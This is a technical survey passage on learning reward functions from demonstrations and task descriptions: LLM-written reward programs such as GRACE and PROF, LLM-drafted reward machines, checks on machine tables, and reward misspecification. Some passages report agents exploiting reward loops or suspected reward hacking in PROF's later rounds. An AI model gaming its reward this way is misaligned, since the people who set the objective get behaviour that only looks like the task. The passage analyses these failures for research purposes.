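Researchers were evolving complete reward programs well before language models could write them. According to *Learning to Win, Lose and Cooperate through Reward Signal Evolution* (2021), Niekum and colleagues used genetic programming in 2010 to replace an exhaustive search over reward functions. *Human-Readable Programs as Actors of Reinforcement Learning Agents Using Critic-Moderated Evolution* (2024) adds that Niekum's group combined simple operators in the PushGP system and found better rewards for changing gridworlds. Like Eureka, this search needs a fitness function to rank the candidates.

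Symbolic regression is a related technique that looks for a compact formula to fit a set of numbers. *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes its use for policies, value functions and models of the environment. Applying it to rewards requires reward values to fit, which demonstrations don't contain. One could first train a neural reward model on the demonstrations and fit a formula to its outputs, but the formula would reproduce the model's mistakes.

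In *GRACE*, developed at Apple, Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2026) require only that a reward program give high values to expert states and low values to negative ones, so they need neither a fitness function for policies nor reward values. Expert states come from the demonstrations, and negative states at first from an agent acting at random. A language model can also sort the demonstrations, keeping the states that complete the task as expert states and moving the rest to the negatives.

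The language model writes a first set of programs from the demonstrations, and an evolutionary search improves them. The fitness of a program r is

f(r) = average of log D(s) over expert states + average of log(1 − D(s)) over negative states

where D(s) = exp(r(s)) / (exp(r(s)) + π(a | s)).

The formula comes from adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), a neural method related to GAIL. D(s) estimates the probability that state s came from the expert, and π(a | s) is the policy's probability of taking action a in that state. If π(a | s) is 0.25 and a program returns 2 for expert states and −3 for negative ones, D is 0.97 for the expert states and 0.17 for the negative ones, and the fitness is about −0.2. If the two rewards were swapped, the fitness would be about −5.2.

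In each generation, the search picks parent programs, favouring fitter ones, and asks the language model to revise them. The prompt contains the parent's code, some of the states it scored wrongly, and the rewards it gave them. The model can also write a debugging function, whose output appears in later prompts. In one printed example, the model corrects wrong colour codes and adds an object type it had left out. The search then keeps the best programs from the old and new sets combined.

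GRACE can then train an agent with the best program and add the agent's trajectories to the negative examples. Suppose the expert states in the coffee errand are the final states of eight deliveries, and the random walks never reach the office. A program that returns 1 in the office and 0 elsewhere separates the two sets perfectly without checking for coffee. An agent trained on it walks straight to the office. Once that walk is among the negatives, the language model has to write a program that distinguishes it from a delivery. GRACE's prompt lets a program store information during an episode, so a revised version could store `has_coffee`.

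This correction can fail if the agent becomes as good as the demonstrator, because the agent's successful states are then also added to the negatives, and no reward can separate identical behaviour. In the experiments with learner trajectories, GRACE updated the reward only if the reward's fitness on the new data was low.

### How well GRACE's rewards train agents

Sapora and colleagues tested GRACE on 20 tasks in BabyAI, a set of grid puzzles with written instructions. With eight expert trajectories per task, its rewards separated expert from negative states perfectly in held-out data. Sapora and colleagues report this as a fitness of 1.0, which they say means that every expert state received a higher value than the negative states, but their fitness formula cannot exceed 0.

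Agents trained with GRACE's rewards had a higher success rate than agents trained by GAIL on 16 tasks and tied on four, although GAIL had 2,000 expert trajectories per task. With only eight trajectories, GAIL scored close to zero on most tasks. This is strong evidence that GRACE needs fewer demonstrations, but the two methods received different inputs. GRACE's programs read a grid of codes for objects and colours, whereas GAIL's network had to work from images.

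The programs also used information other than behaviour. The printed BabyAI reward reads the target's name from the instruction, and the printed reward for setting a phone timer reads the requested time. In these cases, the language model had to work out how an instruction relates to the state, which is easier than inferring an unstated goal.

For the MuJoCo simulator, Sapora and colleagues did add learner trajectories, in ten rounds. The table shows average returns and gives the number of demonstrations, in brackets, for GAIL and AIRL but not for GRACE.

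| Robot | True reward | GRACE with GPT-4o | GRACE with Qwen3-Coder-30B | GAIL (10) | GAIL (200) | AIRL (200) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,212 | 2,143 | 2,106 | 1,902 | 2,056 | 2,028 |
| Walker | 2,675 | 2,072 | 2,229 | 790 | 1,982 | 2,108 |
| Ant | 6,239 | 5,707 | 6,085 | 3,871 | 5,521 | 4,308 |
| Humanoid | 6,455 | 5,809 | 5,921 | 4,772 | 6,521 | 6,512 |

GRACE clearly beat GAIL trained on 10 demonstrations. Its advantages over GAIL trained on 200 are small on the first three robots compared with the variation between training runs, which had a standard deviation of about 600 for GRACE on Walker. On Humanoid, GRACE scored about 10% lower than GAIL and AIRL trained on 200 demonstrations. Sapora and colleagues suspect that the language model has trouble reasoning about the long lists of numbers that describe Humanoid's state.

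GRACE made about 2,000 language model calls on average to recover a MuJoCo reward, compared with Eureka's 80 candidates. However, GRACE can score a program in one pass over recorded states, while Eureka has to train a policy for each working candidate.

The printed reward for Hopper shows that a program can be useful without being a good explanation. It refers to features only by number, with no description of what they measure. The language model built it from statistics such as the average difference between expert and negative states. One comment describes a "strong bonus" for negative values of feature 0, because expert states usually have them, but the code subtracts reward for those values. A value of −1 lowers the reward by 2.5 and a value of +1 lowers it by 2, the opposite of the preference described in the comment.

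### What perfect separation leaves open

Whether a program gets a perfect separation score depends on which negative states the test includes. In the phone experiment, the expert trajectories used the Clock app and the negative trajectories used other apps, such as Calculator and Calendar. A program that checked only whether the Clock app was open would separate them perfectly. It would fail only if the language model had also moved earlier Clock screens to the negatives. The test would then depend partly on the model's guess about the goal.

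The program GRACE wrote for setting a timer is much better than this. It compares the digits on the screen with the requested time and gives partial credit for correct digits, and agents trained with GRACE's rewards learned the clock tasks. But these details barely raise the separation score, so they probably come largely from the language model's knowledge of timers. The score also wouldn't reveal a fault in the code. If the app described a timer as "1 hour 5 minutes 0 seconds", the program would ignore the hour and count the timer as correct when the requested time was five minutes.

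GRACE sometimes inferred the wrong objective in BabyAI. On a task where the agent has to open two doors in order, it often proposed a reward that ignored the order. On SortColors, which requires moving two balls to particular rooms, it sometimes rewarded picking up and dropping both balls anywhere. The negative examples came from random agents, which rarely open both doors or pick up and drop both balls, so they didn't rule out these programs. Sapora and colleagues say that a relevant negative example, or treating the agent's own trajectories as negative, would easily fix such errors. That is plausible, but none of the BabyAI experiments used the agent's trajectories.

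Success rates provide a different test, but only on tasks the agent can learn. The table compares three existing levels with three that Sapora and colleagues created, partly so that the language model would not have seen them in its training data.

| Level | Created for the paper? | GRACE | True reward | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenDoorLoc | no | 1.00 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| OpenTwoDoors | no | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.37 |
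| Pickup | no | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| OpenMatchingDoor | yes | 0.35 | 0.79 | 0.20 |
| PlaceBetween | yes | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| SortColors | yes | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

GRACE matches the true reward on SortColors, but both scores are zero, and a reward that ignored the rooms could have got the same result. PlaceBetween is almost as uninformative. OpenMatchingDoor is the only one of the three new levels that agents usually solve with the true reward, and GRACE's success rate there is less than half as high. The new levels therefore do little to rule out that GRACE benefits from prior exposure to similar puzzles.

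The reward for OpenMatchingDoor may be wrong, or it may define success correctly but be badly shaped, which makes the task hard to learn. Something like the second problem happened on OpenTwoDoors, where an early reward left the agent stuck. Sapora and colleagues then gave the language model full expert trajectories and told it to make the reward rise steadily along them, and the agent went on to solve the task.

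A lack of hints cannot fully explain the result on OpenMatchingDoor, because the true reward is also given only for success, and training on it still reaches 0.79. GRACE's hints would have to be misleading, but those in the printed reward for going to an object are not. The agent gets 100 for facing the object and at most 0.5 per step for standing next to it, so the hints add up to no more than 50 over a 100-step episode.

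Comparing the total learned reward for the demonstrations with the total for the agent's failed attempts would help decide between the explanations, but the paper does not report this comparison. If the failed attempts scored higher, the agent would be following a reward that was wrong. If they scored lower, the agent would have failed to find the higher-scoring behaviour.

The shaping step also needs information that demonstrations do not provide directly. Sapora and colleagues use it when a reward separates the recorded states well but leads to poor performance in training, and noticing that poor performance requires either a measure of success or someone to watch the agent. Either one provides part of what Eureka requires from the start.

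On OpenDoorLoc, by contrast, agents trained on GRACE's reward do much better than agents trained on the true one. The true reward comes only at the end of the task, so intermediate rewards can help a lot. Agents' success therefore reflects both how well a reward defines the task and how easy it is to learn from, and strength in one can hide a problem with the other.

### Ranking programs without running an agent

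GRACE can test its best reward by letting an agent act on it. *PROF* (Sun, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) deals with offline imitation learning, where the agent must learn from a fixed dataset and cannot try anything out. The method uses one expert trajectory and a large set of trajectories of unknown quality. It does not rely on behaviour alone, because it also gives a language model a description of the task and its variables.

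PROF ranks reward programs by a dominance score, which rests on two assumptions. The expert's total reward should be at least as high as that of any other trajectory in the dataset, and higher than that of the same trajectory with random noise added. The score is

S = ½ × (share of dataset trajectories with return ≤ λ + share of noisy copies with return < λ)

where λ is the expert's return under the candidate reward, raised by 1% to allow for near ties. PROF makes 10,000 noisy copies by slightly altering the observations and actions. It leaves the last step unchanged, since noise there could turn a success into a failure.

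If 95% of the dataset and 90% of the noisy copies fall below the threshold, the score is 0.925. A reward that is always 0 scores 0.5, because every trajectory ties with the expert and ties count only in the first half. A penalty for jerky movement could score well in the second half on any task, since added noise makes movement jerky. Sun and colleagues interpret a high score as closer alignment with human preferences, but the two assumptions generate all the preferences, and nobody compares any trajectories.

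The language model writes five programs, and PROF scores them. The model then explains why the best program is better than the worst, suggests improvements and writes five revisions of the best. One or two rounds are enough. The highest-scoring program assigns a reward to every step in the dataset, and a standard offline algorithm trains a policy on the labeled data.

Sun and colleagues tested PROF on the D4RL benchmark. They used the true reward to choose the expert demonstration, taking the trajectory with the highest return. On nine locomotion datasets, PROF's total score was 724.8, compared with 713.3 for SEABO, which rewards similarity to the expert, and 692.4 for the true reward. Nearly all of PROF's lead over SEABO comes from one Hopper dataset, where PROF scored 108.3 and SEABO 97.5. On six maze datasets, the totals were 409.4 for PROF, 400.8 for SEABO and 378.0 for the true reward,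 and PROF had the highest score on five of the six.

Policy performance peaked after one round of revision on the locomotion tasks and after two on the mazes, and further rounds made it worse. PROF keeps every program and selects the one with the highest dominance score, so the selected program's score cannot fall from one round to the next. The programs selected after the peak therefore ranked the expert at least as well as the earlier ones did, but produced worse policies. Sun and colleagues suggest that reward hacking may be partly responsible.

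Human judgement could supply preferences that these automatic rules miss. Sun and colleagues mention ICPL, a 2024 method that, like Text2Reward, uses human feedback to improve reward code. According to *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Zeng and colleagues generated reward functions from video demonstrations in 2024. In *Discovering High Level Patterns from Simulation Traces*, Memery and Subr (2026) evolve small programs that detect events such as collisions. This could reduce the work of defining events for a sketch, although their reward programs come from stated goals, not expert behaviour.

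*Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026) describes ELEMENTAL, in which a vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text, writes the feature functions, and inverse reinforcement learning uses them to construct the reward. Zhou and Li's method also learns numbers from demonstrations, but a person has to write the code that uses them.

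## Language models that write reward machines

When a language model writes a reward as ordinary code, people usually find mistakes in the code by training an agent on it or reading it closely. Roger Creus Castanyer, Glen Berseth, Zhe Xu, Alessandra Russo and others instead have a language model propose the objective but require it to be a finite automaton, an approach between free-form code and the older searches over automata. A program can check some properties of an automaton before any training, and a person can step through it one label at a time. An agent can also reuse what it learned in one machine state when a similar state appears in another task.

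Dividing a task into stages may also make its reward function easier to write. *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026) argues that Text2Reward, Eureka and REvolve produce complicated rewards and depend on human feedback or long searches because they treat a task as a whole.

### From a task description to a machine

Creus Castanyer, Mohamed and colleagues (2025), in *ARM-FM*, give a language model a written task and a picture of the environment. The model, GPT-4o in most of their experiments, writes a reward machine, a Python function that detects each event in the machine, and a plain-language instruction for each machine state. In the DoorKey task, the agent has to pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal square. The model wrote this machine:

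| State | Event | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₀ | the agent has the key | u₁ | 0.2 |
| u₁ | the door is open | u₂ | 0.3 |
| u₁ | the agent no longer has the key | u₀ | −0.2 |
| u₂ | the agent is at the goal | u₃ | 1.0 |

Every state also has an "else" line, which keeps the machine in that state when none of the listed events occurs. The event functions together form the labelling function, and they read the simulator's internal state. For example, the function for having the key checks whether the agent is carrying an object of type "key".

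A second language model is prompted to check each draft for missing events, unreachable states, unintended loops and rewards that an agent could exploit, and to finish with either "no changes needed" or a list of fixes. The first model then revises the machine. Another pair of prompts is used to criticise and revise the event functions. A person can replace the second model in any round.

DoorKey needed three rounds and no human correction, and the Craftium task described below needed no correction either. People did step in elsewhere:

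- In UnlockPickup, the first machine ignored the possibility that the agent might drop the key.
- In KeyCorridor, the machine had too few intermediate rewards, so a person suggested rewarding the agent for crossing doors or entering new rooms.
- In the robot-arm tasks, agents learned to grasp the object without moving it to its target. A person rescaled the rewards and kept the events.

Drafting takes little compute compared with Eureka's search, but the robot arm's problem was in its behaviour, which is hard to predict from a draft.

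### Sharing skills between machines

Earlier methods often train a separate policy for each machine state, so an agent that has learned to fetch a blue key in one task must relearn this in the next. Creus Castanyer and colleagues train a single policy π(a | s, z), where z is an embedding of the current machine state's instruction. An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model computes from a text, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The instruction "Pick up a blue key" therefore produces nearly the same z whichever machine it comes from.

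In one demonstration, an agent trained on two tasks solved a third with no further training. The third task had its own reward machine, but its stages resembled those of the first two tasks. Another experiment trained one agent on up to ten tasks at once in XLand-MiniGrid, a collection of grid puzzles. Only the full method, which provides both the machine's rewards and the embeddings, kept a high success rate. Agents given only the rewards lacked information about which stage they were in, and agents given only the embeddings received too little reward to learn from. Creus Castanyer and colleagues claim transfer without further training only for new combinations of familiar stages within one environment.

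This kind of transfer depends on the instructions being correct. During training, the agent can learn from rewards what a badly worded instruction means, but when it attempts a new task without training, it must rely on the wording alone.

### How well the agents did

On three MiniGrid tasks with long chains of keys, doors and obstacles, the agent with the reward machine reached nearly the maximum reward. Creus Castanyer and colleagues also tested the same learning algorithm on its own, the algorithm with a curiosity bonus, and a language model that chose the actions directly, and none of these made progress. In Craftium, a 3D world similar to Minecraft, an agent has to gather wood, stone and iron before it can mine a diamond. PPO learned the whole sequence with the machine and almost nothing without it. On most of the tested robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World benchmark, agents succeeded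 more often with the machine than with a reward for success alone. Each result is an average over three training runs.

These experiments are good evidence that the machines supply useful intermediate rewards. They do not show that a machine works better than free-form code, because the baselines do not include Eureka. The baselines also lack a handwritten reward machine. ARM-FM adds the machine's rewards to the environment's reward, which still defines success, much as the fitness function does in Eureka. An agent can therefore succeed even if the machine's description of the task is slightly wrong.

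When several open models wrote reward machines for 1,000 XLand-MiniGrid tasks, the larger models were correct more often, and Mistral-Small was better at writing the machines than the event functions. However, another language model judged their correctness, and no person corrected any of the drafts.

### Proposals that observed rewards can overrule

Meshkat Alsadat, Gaglione and colleagues (2024), in *Using Large Language Models to Automate and Expedite Reinforcement Learning*, give the language model less control over the reward machine. They ask GPT-3.5-Turbo to act as an expert on American traffic rules and list the steps of a manoeuvre, such as a right turn. They then prompt it to match the steps to propositions and turn them into an automaton. The automaton accepts the label sequences that might earn a positive reward and rejects the rest, but it doesn't assign rewards itself. As in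 JIRP, a SAT solver then looks for the smallest reward machine that agrees with the rewards observed so far, but here it considers only machines that never give a positive reward for a sequence the automaton rejects.

In the coffee errand without plants, the wrong reward machines JIRP inferred included a one-state machine that rewarded any visit to the office and a two-state machine that counted blank labels. Suppose the language model's automaton accepts only walks that visit the coffee machine and later end at the office. Both wrong reward machines reward some walks that never visit the coffee machine, so the solver would exclude them immediately. After a single successful delivery, the solver would have to choose a reward machine that records a visit to the coffee machine. It might still choose one in which a second visit cancels the first, since neither the automaton nor the delivery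 rules this out.

If the agent earns a positive reward on a sequence the automaton rejects, the automaton must be wrong. The algorithm then adds the sequence to the prompt and requests a new automaton. After a fixed number of requests, it continues learning without the language model. Rewards can only reveal that an automaton is too strict. An automaton that accepted every walk ending at the office would never be contradicted, but it would do no harm, because the solver still has to match the observed rewards.

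Meshkat Alsadat and colleagues prove that the algorithm almost surely reaches an optimal policy even if the language model gives the worst possible answers. Episodes must last at least

max( 2|M|·(|A| + 1)·n, |M|·(|A| + 1)² )

steps, where |M| is the number of environment states, |A| the number of states in the true machine and n the number in the largest suggested automaton. With 108 positions, a two-state machine and a three-state suggestion, that is 1,944 steps. The JIRP proof required about 2 × 10³³. The language model deserves no credit for this improvement, since the term that leaves out its automaton is only 972 steps.

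Meshkat Alsadat and colleagues report that the suggestions made learning converge 30% faster in two simulated driving tasks, with five runs each. In one task, the first automaton required the car to pass a particular intersection, although only the destination mattered. The language model dropped this requirement after a counterexample. When the algorithm kept a wrong automaton without asking for a new one, learning could take longer than with no suggestion. Two small tasks are weak evidence for a general speed-up, but the design limits the damage from a bad suggestion. ARM-FM has no such safeguard because its machine stays fixed during training.

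### Reading events from images

ARM-FM's event functions need access to the simulator's internal state, which a robot with a camera does not have. *RM-VLM* replaces them with a vision-language model. A language model first reads all the task descriptions for an environment and proposes a shared set of propositions, then writes a reward machine for each task. The vision-language model answers questions about images, such as "Is the drawer open?" The experiments use Gemma-4-31B for both jobs.

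A single wrong answer from the vision-language model could put the reward machine in the wrong state, so RM-VLM keeps a probability for every machine state and rewards the agent for changes in the expected total reward. Suppose the task is to reach a red object on a grid where every object has a colour and a shape. If the model outputs "red" but no shape, the output is probably a mistake, and in the paper's worked example the probability that the agent is still in the initial state stays at 94%. If the model outputs "red" and "circle", the probability that the task is finished rises to 84%.

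*RM-VLM* tests the drafting separately, with ten runs on each of 12 tasks. A draft counts as correct if its shortest successful label sequences, up to a length of 15, match those of an expert's machine. The language model drafted a correct machine in 114 of 120 runs when it also wrote the propositions, and in all 120 when it was given the expert's propositions. The six incorrect drafts were malformed, for example with two conflicting transitions for the same label.

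This success depended on letting the model write a separate small machine for each independent goal. A program then combined the machines. For "open both the drawer and the window", one machine tracks the drawer and another the window. When the model had to write a single machine that covered every valid order, it failed in all ten runs on this task and on two others with several valid orders.

The policy results use the expert's propositions and machines, so they measure how well a correct machine works with labels from images. The table gives the range of success rates over four tasks per environment for policies trained on recorded data. The baselines either imitate the recorded behaviour or use the vision-language model to evaluate the whole task.

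| Environment | Best baseline on each task | RM-VLM |
|---|---|---|
| GeoGrid (coloured shapes on a grid) | 0.00 to 0.34 | 0.95 to 1.00 |
| OGBench-Scene (robot arm) | 0.02 to 0.73 | 0.53 to 0.98 |
| MiniWorld-Pickup (3D room) | 0.18 to 0.44 | 0.56 to 0.93 |

(One GeoGrid score counts completed cycles relative to a run with perfect labels.)

RM-VLM scored lowest, 0.53, on a task where the robot has to close and lock a drawer and a window. With perfect labels, it scored 0.97. The vision-language model correctly judged whether the window was fully open in only 59% of images. A different training algorithm reached 0.92 with the same imperfect labels, so the labels were only part of the problem. RM-VLM also needs some trajectories with correct labels to estimate how often the vision-language model is wrong.

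### What a program can check

A reward machine is a finite table, so a program can check every row without a simulator or a trained agent. No algorithm can perform the same checks on arbitrary Python code in every case. Here are five faulty drafts for the coffee errand, one of which adds the proposition *spilled*.

| Draft | Error | Can a program find it in the table? |
|---|---|---|
| Fetching coffee leads to u₂, but only u₁ has a row for the office | The robot can never finish | Yes, by following the transitions from u₀ |
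| u₁ has no row for an empty label | A transition is missing | Yes, by checking all eight labels in each state |
| Fetching coffee pays 0.5, and spilling it pays −0.2 and leads back to u₀ | Each loop earns 0.3 | Yes, by adding up the rewards around each loop |
| The office leads from u₀ to u₁, and coffee then leads to *done* | The stages are in the wrong order | No |
| No row mentions plants | A condition is missing | No |

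The loop in the third draft would change what the robot does, because fetching and spilling coffee at the machine forever gives a higher return than delivering it. With γ = 0.9, the loop gives about 1.68, while delivery gives 0.5 + 0.729, or about 1.23. If the reward for spilling were −0.5, the loop would give only about 0.26.

Creus Castanyer and colleagues give a similar condition, arguing that a machine preserves the optimal policy if no loop has a positive total reward and the final reward exceeds everything the agent could earn without finishing. They only sketch the proof, and with discounting, a bonus for an optional stage could still lead the agent to take a longer route. They say that all their machines meet the loop condition, but the Meta-World machine printed in the paper does not. It gives 0.20 for approaching the object and 0.40 for grasping it, then subtracts only 0.40 when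 the agent lets go and returns to the initial state, so each loop earns 0.20. Finishing the task earns at most 2.90 from the machine, so before discounting, 15 loops earn more. A person had rescaled these rewards, so the language model may not have introduced the positive loop.

The printed Craftium machine has a transition to a state that is not on its list of states, and it assigns rewards for stone, iron and diamonds to transitions that do not exist. The agent learned the whole sequence, so the machine used in training probably differed from the printed one. A short program could have found all these errors. ARM-FM uses a language model, and sometimes a person, to look for such errors, and suggests formal verification as future work.

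ARM-FM's "else" lines make some missing transitions harder to find. If a draft omits the row for dropping a key, the "else" line covers that event and the machine stays in its current state. The table is then complete, so an automated check doesn't detect the omission. A person had to correct this kind of omission in UnlockPickup.

Stepping through an example can reveal a wrong order, which no check of the table alone can find, because "office, then coffee" is a valid task for some other robot. The fourth draft wrongly gives a reward of 0 to the successful walk from the start of the report, {}, {coffee}, {}, {}, {office}. The fifth draft correctly gives that walk a reward of 1, so someone would also have to try a walk across a plant to find that draft's mistake. If a person had supplied the list of propositions, a program could detect that no row uses *plant*, but if the language model wrote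 the list as well, as in RM-VLM, *plant* might not be on it.

ARM-FM's machine for the UnlockToUnlock task may contain an error of this kind. After the agent opens the second door, the machine gives a reward of 0.3 for entering the goal room or 1 for picking up a ball, and it terminates after either event. If the ball is inside the room, the agent always gets the smaller reward first and can never get the larger one. Both transitions look correct in the table, so finding the error requires knowing where the ball is.

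The six failed drafts in *RM-VLM* all had checkable errors, which is encouraging. But the task descriptions stated every order and prohibition explicitly, such as "never pick up a box", so the language model only had to translate them. If someone asked for coffee and forgot to mention the plants, a faithful translation would omit them too.

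## The case that symbolic structure hides misspecification

A search over machines or formulas can use only the propositions that someone has given it. If the intended objective depends on anything else, the search cannot find it. The sceptical argument is that symbolic structure makes this kind of failure, called misspecification, harder to notice. It has four premises:

1. Every learning method returns a member of its hypothesis space, such as a machine over the given propositions or a formula that fits a template.
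2. If the intended objective is outside that space, the method returns the best-fitting member anyway.
3. More data of the same kind makes the method more confident in that member.
4. The result is short and readable, so it looks finished.

If all four hold, a wrong choice of structure leads to a tidy, confident mistake that more data will not correct.

A method can only return members of its own hypothesis space, but some methods return nothing when no member fits well enough. JIRP's SAT solver, for example, returns no machine if the observed rewards contradict the labels. Methods that learn from people are more vulnerable to hidden misspecification because they have to allow for human mistakes, so they can treat a contradiction as human error. A later section covers the experimental question of whether readable rewards make people less critical.

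### An invented example: coffee during meetings

Suppose the true rule is "deliver coffee unless a meeting is on", but the only propositions are *coffee*, *office* and *plant*. Someone records 100 demonstrations, at four fixed times a day for five working weeks. The demonstrator delivers coffee in 95 of them and stays away in the other five, which fall on Mondays at ten, when there is a meeting.

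The learner compares two candidates, "always deliver" and "indifferent", which means delivering half the time. It assumes that the person makes a mistake in 10% of demonstrations. The probability of the data is then

- 0.9⁹⁵ × 0.1⁵ ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ under "always deliver"
- 0.5¹⁰⁰ ≈ 7.9 × 10⁻³¹ under "indifferent"

so "always deliver" wins by about 6 × 10²⁰ to 1. The learner treats all five exceptions as noise. They do not even look suspicious, because it expected about ten mistakes.

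If *meeting* had been among the propositions, the true rule would have explained all 100 demonstrations. It would have beaten "always deliver" by (0.9/0.1)⁵, or 59,049 to 1. The demonstrations therefore contain plenty of evidence for the true rule, but the learner can't use it because that rule isn't among its candidates. A robot trained on "always deliver" will interrupt every meeting.

The timing of the exceptions would reveal the error. The week has 20 recording times, with five demonstrations at each. There are 75,287,520 ways to choose five demonstrations out of 100, and all five share the same weekly time in only 20 of them, so five random mistakes would all fall at the same time about once in 3.8 million cases.

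But someone has to run this test, and the labels do not include the time. The usual scores do not use it either. For example, the maximum-entropy score of Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues uses only the share of demonstrations that satisfy a formula, so five exceptions on Mondays at ten give the same result as five scattered ones.

### What more data does

A Bayesian learner gives each candidate a posterior probability, which combines its prior probability with how well it predicts the data. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (2006) proves that, under certain conditions, the posterior concentrates near the candidates closest to the truth even if the truth is not among them. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) gives the same result for a finite list of candidates. "Closest" here means having the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence,

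Σ P(x) ln(P(x)/Q(x))

where P(x) is the true probability of an outcome x and Q(x) is the candidate's.

In the meeting example, the divergence is 0.017 nats for "always deliver" and 0.495 for "indifferent". The difference is 0.478, so each new demonstration multiplies the odds in favour of "always deliver" by about 1.6 on average. Another 100 demonstrations like the first 100 would raise the odds to about 3 × 10⁴¹ to 1. The error of 0.017 nats would remain, and the posterior would not reveal it, because it only compares candidates with each other.

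*Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (2026) explains that the posterior from a misspecified model remains valid if one accepts the criterion it optimises. But it is no longer the probability that the person intended a given rule.

A learner can also become confident in one of two candidates that are equally wrong, as *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) describes. Suppose a person delivers coffee half the time, at random, and the only two candidates predict deliveries 80% and 20% of the time. If 55 of 100 demonstrations are deliveries, the odds favour the 80% candidate by 4¹⁰, or about a million to one. More than a third of samples give odds at least this extreme for one candidate or the other.

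The same paper mentions a classification problem with an infinite-dimensional model in which the posterior never stops favouring bad candidates. This may not carry over to reward programs, but it is a reason not to assume that a much larger hypothesis space solves the problem.

### What Markov rewards cannot express

Misspecification can also be an argument for symbolic forms, because Markov rewards are a limited hypothesis space too. Abel and colleagues give the example of a task with two states and two actions, where the agent must choose each action in exactly one state. For example, a robot might have to take the lift in one direction and the stairs in the other. It can take the lift up and the stairs down, or the stairs up and the lift down. If a Markov reward makes both policies optimal, the lift and the stairs are both optimal choices on each floor, so taking the lift both ways is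 also optimal. A reward machine avoids this by recording the robot's last choice.

Such tasks are not rare. Abel and colleagues sampled random tasks in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and under nearly every setting some of the tasks had no Markov reward. They also give an efficient algorithm for deciding whether a task has a Markov reward. The algorithm requires a full description of the environment and the task, such as a list of the acceptable policies, so it is little help to someone still trying to learn the objective.

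In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) identify three broad classes of task that Markov rewards mostly cannot express. Skalse and Abate require a reward to rank all policies correctly, not just pick out the best one, because training in complex environments often fails to find the best policy.

- Multi-objective tasks combine several rewards. A single Markov reward can replace them only if the combination is equivalent to a weighted sum, which rules out "safety first, then speed" in all but trivial cases.
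- Risk-sensitive tasks favour a reliable result over a gamble with a higher average. A common way to model this is to apply a concave function, such as a logarithm, to the return. But if γ is at least 0.5 and two Markov rewards rank all trajectories in the same order, their returns differ only by a constant and a positive scale factor. No Markov reward can therefore have a return equal to the logarithm of another's.
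- Modal tasks depend on what the agent could do, as in "always be able to return to the start". In any single environment, some Markov reward expresses the task. Apart from trivial cases, no single reward does so in every environment.

### What a finite reward machine repairs

A finite reward machine can express some multi-objective tasks. For example, it can reward a robot only for serving two offices on the same trip, because its state can record which office the robot has already served. But no reward machine can express "make the lower of the two offices' average service as high as possible". Suppose the robot can serve only one office per trip. If it always serves the same one, the averages are 1 and 0, so the lower average is 0. If it flips a coin before each trip to choose the office, both averages are 0.5. The instruction therefore ranks the coin flip above both fixed choices. But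 under any reward for trajectories, the coin flip's expected reward is the average of the fixed choices' expected rewards, so it cannot be higher than both.

A reward machine can express risk-sensitive tasks if there are only finitely many possible totals. For a robot that makes at most ten deliveries per episode, a machine with 11 states can give 1 for the first delivery, √2 − 1 ≈ 0.41 for the second, √3 − √2 ≈ 0.32 for the third, and so on. Without discounting, n deliveries earn √n in total. Each delivery is worth less than the one before, so the robot has a reason to avoid gambles.

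Reward machines still cannot express modal tasks, because they only read labels that describe what has happened. Skalse and Abate note that LTL has the same limitation. A designer could add the proposition "the start is reachable from here", but its labelling function would need a model of each new environment.

A finite machine also cannot count without limit. Suppose the robot should return exactly as many empty cups as it has delivered coffees. At least two of the n + 1 histories with 0, 1, 2, …, n deliveries must leave a machine with n states in the same state. If those are the histories with three and five deliveries, for example, the machine will reward the return of three cups in both cases or in neither.

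Researchers have extended reward machines to remove this limit. *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds a stack, a memory in which only the top item is accessible. The machine can then add an item for each coffee and remove one for each cup. *Counting Reward Automata* (2023) adds counters, which in principle let the machine recognise every pattern that a computer program can.

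A large enough finite machine would be adequate for a real office, but a learner that prefers small machines may not find it. If no recorded day had more than three deliveries, the smallest machine that fits the data may well be wrong from the fourth delivery onwards.

*On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 ways of stating an objective and concludes that none is both highly expressive and easy to optimise with current techniques. Linear temporal logic (LTL) and reward machines can each express objectives that the other cannot.

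Suppose an agent acts forever and has a constant chance of stepping on a plant at each time step. If that chance is zero, the agent satisfies the LTL formula G ¬plant ("never step on a plant") with probability 1. If the chance is positive, however small, the agent will almost surely step on a plant eventually, so the probability of satisfying the formula is 0. A discounted reward machine cannot reproduce this jump, because its expected return changes only slightly when the policy changes slightly. But an LTL formula is only true or false, so it cannot strictly rank three deterministic policies in a deterministic environment, whereas numerical rewards can.

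### Wrong models of the demonstrator

A learner can also be wrong about the person giving the demonstrations. In the meeting example, the learner assumes a 10% error rate, but the person made no mistakes.

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask which false assumptions about the demonstrator are harmless given unlimited data. Suppose the learner assumes that the demonstrator turns a reward into a policy through a function f, but the actual function is g. If the true reward is R*, the learner observes the policy g(R*) and returns some reward R with f(R) = g(R*). The mistake is harmless for finding the best behaviour if R always has the same optimal policies as R*. A stricter test requires R to rank all policies in the same order as R*.

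They analyse three common assumptions about how the demonstrator chooses actions. The first is that the demonstrator always acts optimally. The second, Boltzmann rationality, is that the probability of an action grows exponentially with its value, at a rate set by a temperature parameter. The third is maximum causal entropy, which Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia use to infer specifications and which includes a weight for how much randomness the demonstrator adds.

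| Learner's assumption | Mistakes that preserve the optimal policies | Mistakes that preserve the whole ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | None | None |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any, if the demonstrator takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often | Only a wrong temperature |
| Maximum causal entropy | Some, but they have no simple description | Only a wrong weight for randomness |

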